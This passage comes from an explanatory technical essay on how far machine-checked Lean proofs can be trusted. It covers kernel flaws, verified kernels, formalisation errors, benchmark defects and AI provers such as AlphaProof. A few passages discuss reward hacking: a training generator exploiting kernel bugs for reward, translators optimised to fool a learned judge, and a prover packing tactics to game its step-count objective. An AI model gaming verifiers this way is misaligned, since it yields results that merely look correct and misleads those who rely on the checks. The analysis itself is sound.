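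A kernel can wrongly accept a declaration without having a soundness bug. In January, the only declaration nanoda wrongly accepted was labelled as a theorem, but its type wasn't a proposition. Breitner called the case borderline because nobody could use it to prove `False`, but he kept the test because the official kernel enforces the rule.

The nine entries' mistakes overlap far more than independent errors would. They wrongly accepted invalid proofs 29 times, but on only 14 of the 97 invalid proofs, and six entries accepted the same one. Sixteen of the 29 errors were on five tests of nested types, the feature behind the Collatz disproof. One entry still accepts a nested type with a bad unused parameter, which appears to be the Collatz flaw. Part of the overlap arises because some entries are versions of the same program, but the six that accepted the same invalid proof come from at least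 four projects. Programmers working separately seem to make the same mistakes on difficult parts of Lean's logic.

AI can now write new kernels with little effort, but those kernels aren't necessarily independent. Claude Code, an AI agent, wrote one of the entries using Vow, a new programming language intended for such agents. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the entry as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the entry accepted two of the invalid proofs, including the one that five other entries also accepted. Kernels written by the same AI model could share mistakes even if they are in different languages, because the model may get a rule wrong in the same way each time.

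A perfect score shows that a checker resists the tricks in the test collection, many of which come from flaws that people have already found and fixed. It is much weaker evidence that the checker would resist tricks nobody has thought of. The ranking also encourages authors to add shortcuts, because an entry that accepts no invalid proofs and rejects no valid ones can move up only by getting faster. The grouped equalities in the official kernel were such a shortcut.

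### Does Lean's kernel do too much?

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in July with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He objects to the design of kernels like Lean's because they contain a lot of machinery, and a mistake in any of it can lead to a false theorem. He says he isn't gloating. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he allows that "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

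Isabelle and HOL Light keep most of this machinery outside the kernel. When a user of HOL Light defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel finds existing mathematical objects that behave like trees. It uses the kernel's basic rules to prove that these objects obey the laws of trees, including induction. After that proof, it calls the kernel to introduce a new type with those properties. If the program omits a check on a parameter, it may fail or define the wrong type, but, like a faulty tactic, it can't produce a false theorem.

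Lean's kernel handles new types itself and calculates with them. This calculation is a great practical advantage because it can keep proofs short. HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation, so a program has to spell out a long computation as a series of basic logical steps.

The 2026 record mostly supports Paulson. The flaws with phantom parameters, recursors and data extracted from proofs all involved features that HOL Light's kernel doesn't have. A small kernel doesn't rule out flaws like the overflowing counter, because every kernel depends on the runtime beneath it. But HOL Light has fewer users than Lean and may have faced less adversarial testing, so we can't tell from the record how many bugs AI models would find in it with the same effort.

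De Moura defends Lean's approach on the grounds that its kernels are open and diverse. Anyone can read the code, attack it or write another kernel from scratch. A flaw found in one kernel becomes a test for all the others, so the kernels should converge on correctness over time. The speed of the repairs and the growth of the Arena support this argument.

How well this works depends on who finds each flaw first. Kumar and Selsam published or reported the flaws they found, whereas a generator in training would exploit them for reward. Convergence also requires people to fix flaws faster than new features and shortcuts introduce them. A smaller kernel would help too, because diverse kernels are easier to write and test when the logic they implement is simple. The two positions are therefore compatible, although Lean can't adopt much of Paulson's design without giving up some of the calculation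 its users rely on.

### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Tests can't cover every possible input, but a mathematical proof can. To prove a kernel correct, researchers write down the rules of its logic in a proof assistant and establish up to three things:

1. The rules are sound, so they never lead from true statements to a false one.
2. The kernel's program follows the rules.
3. The machine code does what the program says.

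The most complete work of this kind concerns HOL Light's logic. Harrison had verified the basic rules without those for making definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added definitions, which matter because a bad definition can introduce a contradiction. They proved the whole set of rules sound, along with an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a dialect of ML. (The first author is the same Ramana Kumar who published the Collatz disproof.)

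Candle, a later system, turns this verified kernel into a usable version of HOL Light. CakeML's compiler has its own machine-checked proof of correctness, so Candle's guarantee extends to the machine code. Any theorem Candle prints follows from the rules of the logic, even if the user's proof-search code is faulty or hostile.

MetaRocq does similar work for Rocq, using Rocq itself. Its developers have proved that a checker for most of Rocq's core logic accepts exactly what the rules allow. The published proof leaves out some features, such as modules for organising definitions. It also assumes that every calculation in the logic eventually stops, a property that implies the logic is consistent.

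Lean4Lean is the project to do this for Lean, and its checker is listed in the table above as lean4lean. The checker can process Lean's entire mathematical library, taking 20% longer than the official kernel. Its author, Carneiro, has described Lean's rules formally and proved parts of the checker correct, and this work had already exposed a soundness bug in Lean before 2026. There is a pen-and-paper proof that the rules are sound, but the published work doesn't include a machine-checked version.

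| Project | Are the rules sound? | Does the program follow the rules? | Is the machine code right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | proved, assuming some set theory | proved | proved |
| MetaRocq | assumed in part | proved for most of the core logic | partly proved |
| Lean4Lean | proved on paper | proved for parts of the program | not proved |

The verification of lean4lean didn't protect it from the Collatz flaw. Its developers had copied the official kernel's handling of data types, including the missing check. The finished proofs evidently don't cover that part of the program. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, the program is "not really an independent implementation" because it derives directly from the official kernel. It now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but it also rejects seven of the 150 valid ones.

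HOL Light's kernel is far smaller than Lean's, and its verification is much further along. Keeping features out of the kernel leaves fewer places for bugs and also makes a complete proof of correctness feasible.

### What remains beneath a verified kernel

Some assumption about the logic always remains, because no consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Candle's proof assumes a form of set theory, and MetaRocq's assumes that every calculation eventually stops. Few mathematicians doubt these assumptions, and a reader can examine them much more easily than thousands of lines of code.

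Another program has to check the proof that a kernel is correct. Lean's own kernel checks the proofs about lean4lean, so a soundness bug in Lean could in principle let a mistake in them pass. This is unlikely if people write the proofs honestly, since the 2026 bugs with published details all had to be triggered deliberately. The risk would be greater if the proofs were written by an AI system that had learned to exploit the kernel. Candle's developers reduce the circularity by checking their proofs in HOL4, a different program from the one they verify.

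Even a correct kernel may run on software that has bugs. A completed proof of lean4lean would not cover the runtime's reference counters, which Lean's logic does not represent, so an attacker could still have exploited the counter that overflowed.

Lean's kernel also relies on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, so Lean's build process has rejected them since September. Candle avoids this kind of dependency because its verified compiler includes verified code for memory management and large numbers.

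The last layer is hardware. A proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves as specified, but a real processor may have design errors, or a memory fault may change a bit while the checker is running. Repeating the check on a different type of machine makes a random fault very unlikely to affect the result. It also guards against a design error, unless both processors share it.

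## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Even a perfect kernel on a perfect machine checks only the proof of the statement it receives. Someone has to translate the original claim into that statement, and the kernel can't check the translation. Comparator doesn't solve this problem, because a person or a model has to write the theorem in its challenge file, and that theorem may not mean what they intended.

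### A true theorem about nothing

*Twin primes* are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. For any such pair above 3, the number between them is a multiple of 6. Suppose a model translates this fact into Lean and types `p + 1` where the second prime should be `p + 2`:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem between_twins (p : Nat) (hp : p.Prime)
    (hq : (p + 1).Prime) (h3 : 3 < p) : 6 ∣ p + 1 := by
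  have h1 := hp.eq_two_or_odd
  have h2 := hq.eq_two_or_odd
  omega
```

The conclusion, that 6 divides *p* + 1, is the intended one. But no *p* above 3 satisfies both `hp` and `hq`, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The theorem is therefore *empty*, or vacuously true.

The proof depends on this defect. The two `have` lines record that a prime is either 2 or odd, and `omega` then derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same three lines would also prove that *p* = 100. The kernel correctly accepts both theorems, and a list of their axioms would look normal.

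One warning sign is that the proof is too easy. A proof of the real theorem has to use the fact that neither *p* nor *p* + 2 is a multiple of 3, and this one doesn't. A more reliable test is to replace the conclusion with `False`. If the proof still works, the hypotheses are contradictory. Finding an example that meets all the hypotheses, as *p* = 5 does in the intended theorem, shows that they are not contradictory, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes.

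Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One problem, from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word that repeats every *N* letters and no sooner. The formal statement expressed "no sooner" by requiring that the word not repeat after any smaller number of letters, including zero. Every word "repeats" after zero letters, so no word met the condition. A model derived `False` from the hypotheses and so proved the formal statement without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the error.

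### Other mistakes in translation

Most faulty statements aren't empty. The first four examples below come from the same study's collection, and the last is a standard mistake the study also lists.

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected definition | The smallest whole number with 1/2 < *n*/9 is 5. Lean read the fractions as whole-number division, which drops remainders, so 1/2 became 0 and the smallest *n* became 9. | The statement is false |
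| Missing condition | Joining 997 points in pairs gives at least 1,991 different midpoints. The translation allowed all the points to coincide. | The statement is false |
| Missing condition | An exercise asks for a certain subgroup for some prime *p*. The translation left out "prime", and *p* = 1 works. | The proof is trivial |
| Missing part | An olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The translation included only the inequality. | The proof is easier |
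| Changed quantifier | A function is continuous at a point if, for every tolerance, some distance keeps the output within it. The translation requires one distance that works for every tolerance. | The theorem covers only functions that are constant near the point |

Many unexpected definitions arise because Lean's functions must return a value for every input. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, any number divided by zero is 0, and the square root of a negative number is 0. These conventions are harmless when a statement excludes such inputs, but a translator can easily forget to exclude them.

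False statements waste a prover's time, and trivial ones produce meaningless successes. Trivial statements also make up a larger share of the proved theorems than of the original translations. As a made-up example, suppose that of 100 translations, 90 are faithful, five are false and five are trivial. A prover that succeeds on 30% of the faithful statements and all the trivial ones proves 32 theorems, of which five, or 16%, are trivial.

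This has happened with open problems. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### How to read a machine-checked theorem

The problem is much older than AI provers. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Pollack separated two questions: whether the formal proof is a correct derivation, and whether it proves the right theorem. People can answer the first by running a small independent checker. Pollack proposed that they answer the second by using the checker to read the axioms, the definitions and the final statement.

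That requires the checker to display formulas faithfully. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) examined proof assistants whose displayed formulas could mislead a reader, including HOL Light, Isabelle, Mizar and the system now called Rocq. Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, gives an example from HOL Light, which displayed this theorem about natural numbers:

`?x. !y. y = x`

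In HOL Light's notation, the displayed theorem means that some number equals every number, which is false. But HOL Light had proved only that some *x* equals a variable named `!y. y`. The logic was sound and the theorem was trivial; only the display was wrong. The LongCat prover's redefined symbols misled readers in a similar way, by giving familiar text a new meaning.

Adams argued that independent experts should audit major formal proofs, and demonstrated the method on part of Flyspeck, the project that formalised Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The audited part had about 450,000 lines of proof scripts. Instead of reading them, Adams exported the proof steps, replayed them in a second system with a more reliable display, and read the resulting theorem.

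The theorem said that three assumptions, which other parts of Flyspeck establish, imply `the_kepler_conjecture`. That name stands for a formula of a few lines. For every packing of spheres of radius 1, there must be a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of sphere centres inside a ball of radius *r* is at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

This doesn't look much like a claim about density, so Adams had to work out why it is one. Each sphere has 1/*r*³ of the ball's volume, so dividing the count by *r*³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches zero, and the bound approaches π/√18, or about 74%, which is the density of the grocer's pyramid.

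The formula also depends on the definition of a packing. Adams checked that it requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart, as they must be for spheres of radius 1. A full audit would also check definitions such as distance, ball and number of elements. Adams left those for later and did not examine the three assumptions, which expand into huge expressions. Adams had contributed to Flyspeck and so didn't count this as an independent audit. Still, the method lets an auditor read one statement and the definitions it depends on instead of hundreds of thousands of lines.

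### Defects in benchmarks

Provers' published scores depend on thousands of formal statements, and few people read them all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five benchmarks for defects: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other researchers had corrected or adapted some of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total, many of them duplicates.

The team wrote checkers that look for risky patterns in Lean statements. When one finds a division, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and warns if it can't. Other checkers try small values to find a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

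These programs issued 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the team classed the defect as mechanically certain, for instance because a checker had found a counterexample. The table includes one version of each benchmark, to avoid counting the same problems repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings | Certain defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (full) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (version 2, complete) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
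| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Neither total is an error rate. One statement can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are harmless. When the team checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 42 were real problems. Half of the 398 certain defects are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and a prover can cite these axioms instead of proving anything. The checkers also miss most mistakes of meaning, such as leaving out half of a question, because they never compare the Lean statement with the original problem.

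Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. The team repaired 20 statements with certain defects and ran two provers on both versions. The originals were unprovable, and neither prover solved any of them. After the repairs, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the scores instead. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total is no evidence that the individual statements are right.

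### Can a program check the translation?

*Autoformalisation* is translation into formal language by a model. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that go by this name. In one, a faithful formal statement already exists and the model only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the model must translate the definitions, statements and arguments of a text without changing their meaning. Lean can check whether the model succeeded at the first task but not at the second.

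Researchers test the faithfulness of a translated statement in three main ways.

**Equivalence with a reference.** If an expert has already written a correct formal version, a program can try to prove in Lean that this reference and the new translation imply each other. The kernel checks the proofs, but a wrong translation can still pass. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, since each can be proved without using the other. The empty theorem about *p* and *p* + 1 is therefore equivalent to the real theorem about twin primes. To be useful, the test has to limit the prover to simple rearrangements that couldn't prove either statement from scratch. It may then reject a faithful translation that is phrased very differently. The test also can't be used on new translations that have no reference.

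In **back-translation**, a second model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or a model compares the result with the original text. The second model may repeat the first one's misunderstanding. Given the faulty statement about 1/2 < *n*/9, it would probably write "the smallest *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9 is 5", which matches the original text but hides the fact that the Lean statement uses whole-number division.

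**A learned judge of meaning.** A model reads the original and the Lean statement together and decides whether they match. This needs no reference and works on any subject. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well it works on 92 problems, many with known errors. They asked each model about six kinds of error per problem, making 552 questions:

| Judge (with extended reasoning) | Errors missed | Flags that were false alarms | Correct answers overall |
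|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 76% | 55% |

Almost all the wrong answers were false alarms. Judging by the figures, Claude raised one on about a third of the questions with no problem to find, and GPT-5.2 on about half. Rejecting every flagged statement would discard many good ones, so the researchers recommend using such a judge to choose which statements people should read. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

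The judges did best on missing conditions and wrong definitions, and worst on the category that includes contradictory hypotheses. Mechanical checkers can find some contradictions by proving `False`, so the two methods complement each other.

If a system relies on a learned judge to accept its formal statements, the trusted base again includes a learned verifier. The kernel guarantees the proof, but the claim that the proof settles the original question is only as reliable as the judge. A judge that misses 10% of ordinary mistranslations could miss far more once a model is optimised against it. If a translator is rewarded whenever the judge approves a statement and the prover proves it, training favours statements that look right and are easy to prove. Some of those will be faithful statements of easy problems, but others will be unfaithful, like the theorem about *p* and *p* + 1.

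Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. They show that the task is even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This limits fully general translators, but leaves open how often a good translator succeeds on the statements mathematicians actually write.

In practice, people check the statements that matter most. In September 2025, a Lean Zulip user asked one autoformalisation team how it ensured that its definitions and theorems were right, and Auguste Poiroux replied that team members had checked the critical ones by hand. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes all the code. Someone who doesn't learn this has to trust other people when relying on a Lean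 certificate. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript with Lean certificates. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that a file in the accompanying repository lists twelve main formal theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore check those twelve statements, and any unfamiliar definitions they use, instead of 249 pages of argument.

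The proofs were in good order. The ten main files contained no placeholders, added axioms or compiled evaluation, and OpenAI supplied challenge files so that anyone could run comparator. The formal statements have to be reviewed separately, and according to noze, the repository listed them as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent had reviewed them.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) confirms that the model formalised each argument after people had used it to prepare the manuscripts. Staff helped with the formalisation. The company writes that "we take responsibility for their correctness", but the announcement names no one who compared the formal statements with the original problems, so the repository's label is the best available evidence about the review.

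OpenAI had handled an earlier result differently. In May, after its model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about points at unit distance, OpenAI sent the argument privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. This kind of review checks the meaning and the argument together, but it takes much more expert time per result.

Certificates already influence experts before they have read the details. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem one of the ten results extends, presumed the new proof correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all", though he still expected to need time to understand it (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, 2026). A Lean certificate provides no evidence about credit or originality. The experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research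 misconduct, experts say* (2026) complained that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work on two of the problems.

A larger release in October showed more clearly why statements need to be read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that OpenAI released 722 papers, many with Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests such code needs. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's count that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code"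 could easily have assumed it did.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is true of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever argument it uses. But if that argument differs from the written one, the Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse its steps.

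### A verified program with bugs

The same question arises for software, where the intended claim is often harder to write down. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression software, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original.

This guarantee is useful, but a program that never compresses anything could satisfy it by having both functions return their input unchanged. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would supply a file that no correct compressor would write. The project also has proofs about particular parts, such as its checksums.

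*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, tested lean-zip with such files. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it look for flaws. Claude mainly used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs don't cover.

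One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a header giving a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

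The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Proofs in Lean could not have exposed this flaw or the reference counter overflow.

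A crafted archive could trigger the runtime bug through the same unchecked size in the header. If lean-zip had included a proved theorem that the program never requests more bytes than the archive contains, a 156-byte file could not have triggered either bug.

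## How much can hybrid designs shrink what must be trusted?

Both bugs in lean-zip were in code that no theorem covered. Coverage also determines how much trust a *hybrid design* can remove. Such a design uses learned scores to guide the work and a formal check to judge some or all of the result. If the check covers the whole argument, nobody has to trust the learned parts. If it covers only some of the steps, or only the data used to train a learned verifier, a learned judgement can still let a wrong result through.

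### AlphaProof: learned search with a kernel as judge

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's theorem prover for Lean. The company announced it in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that earlier learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

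AlphaProof's training starts from about a million problems in ordinary language. A version of the Gemini model translates them into Lean, and AlphaProof searches for a proof or disproof of each one. It then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, which prepares it for harder problems. Translation errors do limited damage here because a valid proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem is still a correct example to learn from.

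*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilt this kind of prover on a small scale. A learned *actor* proposes the next tactic, and a learned *critic* estimates how much of the proof remains. Lean runs each proposed tactic immediately, and the search discards those that fail. One tactic can leave several goals. Induction, for example, leaves the zero case and the step from each number to the next. The search works on these goals separately but must solve them all, so the critic's estimate measures the depth of the remaining proof. If the zero case needs two more tactics and the step needs six, the estimate should be six.

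Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the selection rule for their own open prover, which they modelled on AlphaProof. When the search returns to a goal, it follows the tactic with the highest value of

0.99ᵈ + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *d* is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, *P* is the actor's preference for the tactic, *N* is the number of visits to the goal, and *n* is the number of visits to the tactic. The factor *c* grows slowly with *N* and is about 0.032 after 100 visits.

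Suppose the actor assigns a preference of 0.5 to each of two tactics, X and Y, and the search has visited the goal 100 times. It has tried X 60 times, with an estimated five steps remaining, so X scores 0.951 + 0.003 = 0.954. It has tried Y five times, with an estimated 20 steps remaining, so Y scores 0.818 + 0.027 = 0.845. The search therefore continues with X. If the critic is wrong and X is a dead end, the search wastes visits on X until estimates from deeper in that branch lower its score.

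When a set of goals must all be solved, the rule is reversed and favours the goal that looks hardest. One unprovable goal makes the whole set useless, so finding it early saves time.

#### What does a bad guide cost?

Wang and colleagues tested their prover, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, with 32 attempts at each. They then weakened different parts of the system:

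| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 195 |
| Critic's estimate fixed at zero | 193 |
| Learned search for useful library theorems replaced by a rule-based one (SineQuoNon) | 185 |
| The same, with a different rule-based search (MePo) | 165 |
| One-sixteenth of the search steps per attempt | 188 |

With the critic disabled, the system solved only two fewer problems, although its proofs became slightly longer, averaging 17.4 tactics instead of 16.5. Replacing the library search reduced the number solved by up to 30. None of these changes could make a false theorem pass, because Lean rechecked every reported success. A tactic can postpone part of a proof, so the search may mark a theorem as solved when it isn't. The system therefore replays the chosen tactics from the original statement and sends the result through Lean's normal checks.

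The prover did exploit its training objective, which counts tactics, by learning later in training to pack several operations into one tactic. On problems that three versions of the prover all solved, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps before reinforcement learning to 5.2 after it, but the typical step took Lean 3.6 times as long to run. Wang and colleagues consider some of this compression useful, since it can organise a proof around helpful intermediate results. At worst, it wastes computing time, because the compressed proofs were still valid, whereas a generator that learns to score well with a PRM can end up with a wrong solution.

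This protection depends on the final check. Kripner and Straka found that the interactive program they used to run Lean accepted some invalid proofs. They now export every proof as ordinary Lean code and verify it separately.

#### The olympiad result

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and kept training on them.

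People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation would have mattered much more here than in the training problems, because AlphaProof might have proved the wrong theorem. For problems that ask for a final answer, the developers also built informal systems to find it. A wrong answer makes the formal statement false, so a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it. But someone must check that the answer is explicit. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, the answer "all numbers with that property" can be proved correct but is useless. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the Olympiad solutions.

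For an AlphaProof result, the trusted base is the kernel, the axioms, the hand-written statement and its definitions, and the harness. It doesn't include the actor, the critic, the model that translated the training problems or the system that guessed the answer.

#### Successors

Later provers have changed the part that searches for proofs much more than the part that checks them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists results on the 2025 Putnam competition, where Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. It also describes Gauss, an agent that wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss had a detailed plan prepared by people for the 8-dimensional proof but worked from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

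AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind system, can call AlphaProof as a tool. According to the Chinese news report *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026), it solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted and 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic version, built mainly from a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computation on the harder ones. The specialised guide therefore saved computing time, but leaving it out did not make the proofs less trustworthy.

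Without a formal checker, people have to sort correct results from incorrect ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind project in which people graded 200 informal AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". The paper describes a system that turns written proofs into Lean, and argues that complete Lean proofs close this gap between proposed and correct solutions. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers in about 27,000 lines. Lean would expose invalid reasoning, but if a solution misread the problem and the Lean statement repeated the misreading, a valid proof would still pass.

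### Reward-Oracle MCTS: a critic combined with the compiler

AlphaProof's search moves from one Lean goal to the next, while Vamshi and Yang's tree search explores plans in ordinary language. It uses existing provers without further training and gives a language model three roles. A *decomposer* proposes intermediate steps, a *generator* writes complete Lean proofs based on the plan so far, and a *critic* scores the proposed steps.

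Each round chooses branches by the usual rule for Monte Carlo tree search, *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), with *c* set to √2. At the end of the path, the decomposer proposes four next steps. The critic scores each step five times, and the generator writes *S* proofs for it. The reward for a step is the critic's average score, scaled to between 0 and 1, plus the share of the *S* proofs that compile without `sorry`. The search updates the averages along the path with this reward. Four rounds with *S* = 2 use 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 proof attempts.

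With so few rounds, the rule strongly favours branches with few visits. If a parent has had five visits, a branch with two visits and an average reward of 0.9 scores 2.17, while a branch with one visit and a reward of 0.4 scores 2.19, so the search tries the second branch next. This limits how much one overrated step can skew the search.

Vamshi and Yang also ran the search with the critic's score as the only reward. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems solved:

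| Prover and attempts | Plain sampling | Search, critic only | Search, critic plus compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, 32 | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 64 | 76.3% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Goedel 8B, 32 | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Goedel 8B, 64 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 85.6% |

The search did worse than plain sampling in all four comparisons when it used the critic alone, and better in all four when the compiler's results were added. It isn't clear how the compiler's results could have caused the gain, so this is weaker evidence for combining a learned guide with a formal one than it looks. Their share of the reward is zero until a proof compiles. If each attempt is a proof of the whole theorem, as the description suggests, the problem is already solved by then. Until that point, both versions of the search should choose branches in the same way, so some other difference between the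 runs may explain the result. The table also has no version with the compiler's reward alone, which would show whether the critic helps.

Changing the critic had a moderate effect. With the Goedel model in all three roles, the search solved 84.2% of the problems. Using DeepSeek's model as the critic raised this to 86.1%, and using a third model, Kimina, lowered it to 82.7%.

The trusted base is the same as AlphaProof's if the final check is strong enough. An audit of the search's PutnamBench proofs showed that its own test, compilation plus a scan for `sorry`, was not strong enough. For those results, the final check also has to include the list of axioms each theorem depends on.

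### Step rewards from Lean

A formal checker can also supply the step scores for training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean in place of a PRM. The generator writes a complete proof, and a program splits it into tactics and reads Lean's report on each one. If the proof succeeds, every tactic gets a score of 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the one with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The later tactics count as wrong because they build on a step that failed.

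Training combines these step rewards with the usual comparison of whole proofs within a group. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each step reward and adds the result to the credit for the tactic's first token. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which largely determines what happens next. Suppose that two of eight proofs succeed:

| Where the first token appears | Credit from the whole proof | Credit from the step | Total |
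|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | 1.62 | 0.75 | 2.37 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.54 | −0.30 | −0.84 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.89 |

When all eight proofs fail, the tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1. This provides a signal on hard problems without the process reward model that VeriGate uses on such problems.

Training a 7-billion-parameter prover with the combined rewards raised the share of miniF2F problems it solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2%. Training on whole-proof results alone reached about 57.9%, and on step rewards alone 56.8%. On ProofNet, a set of university-level exercises, the combined rewards beat whole-proof rewards by 1.2 percentage points with 32 attempts, but the two were level with 64.

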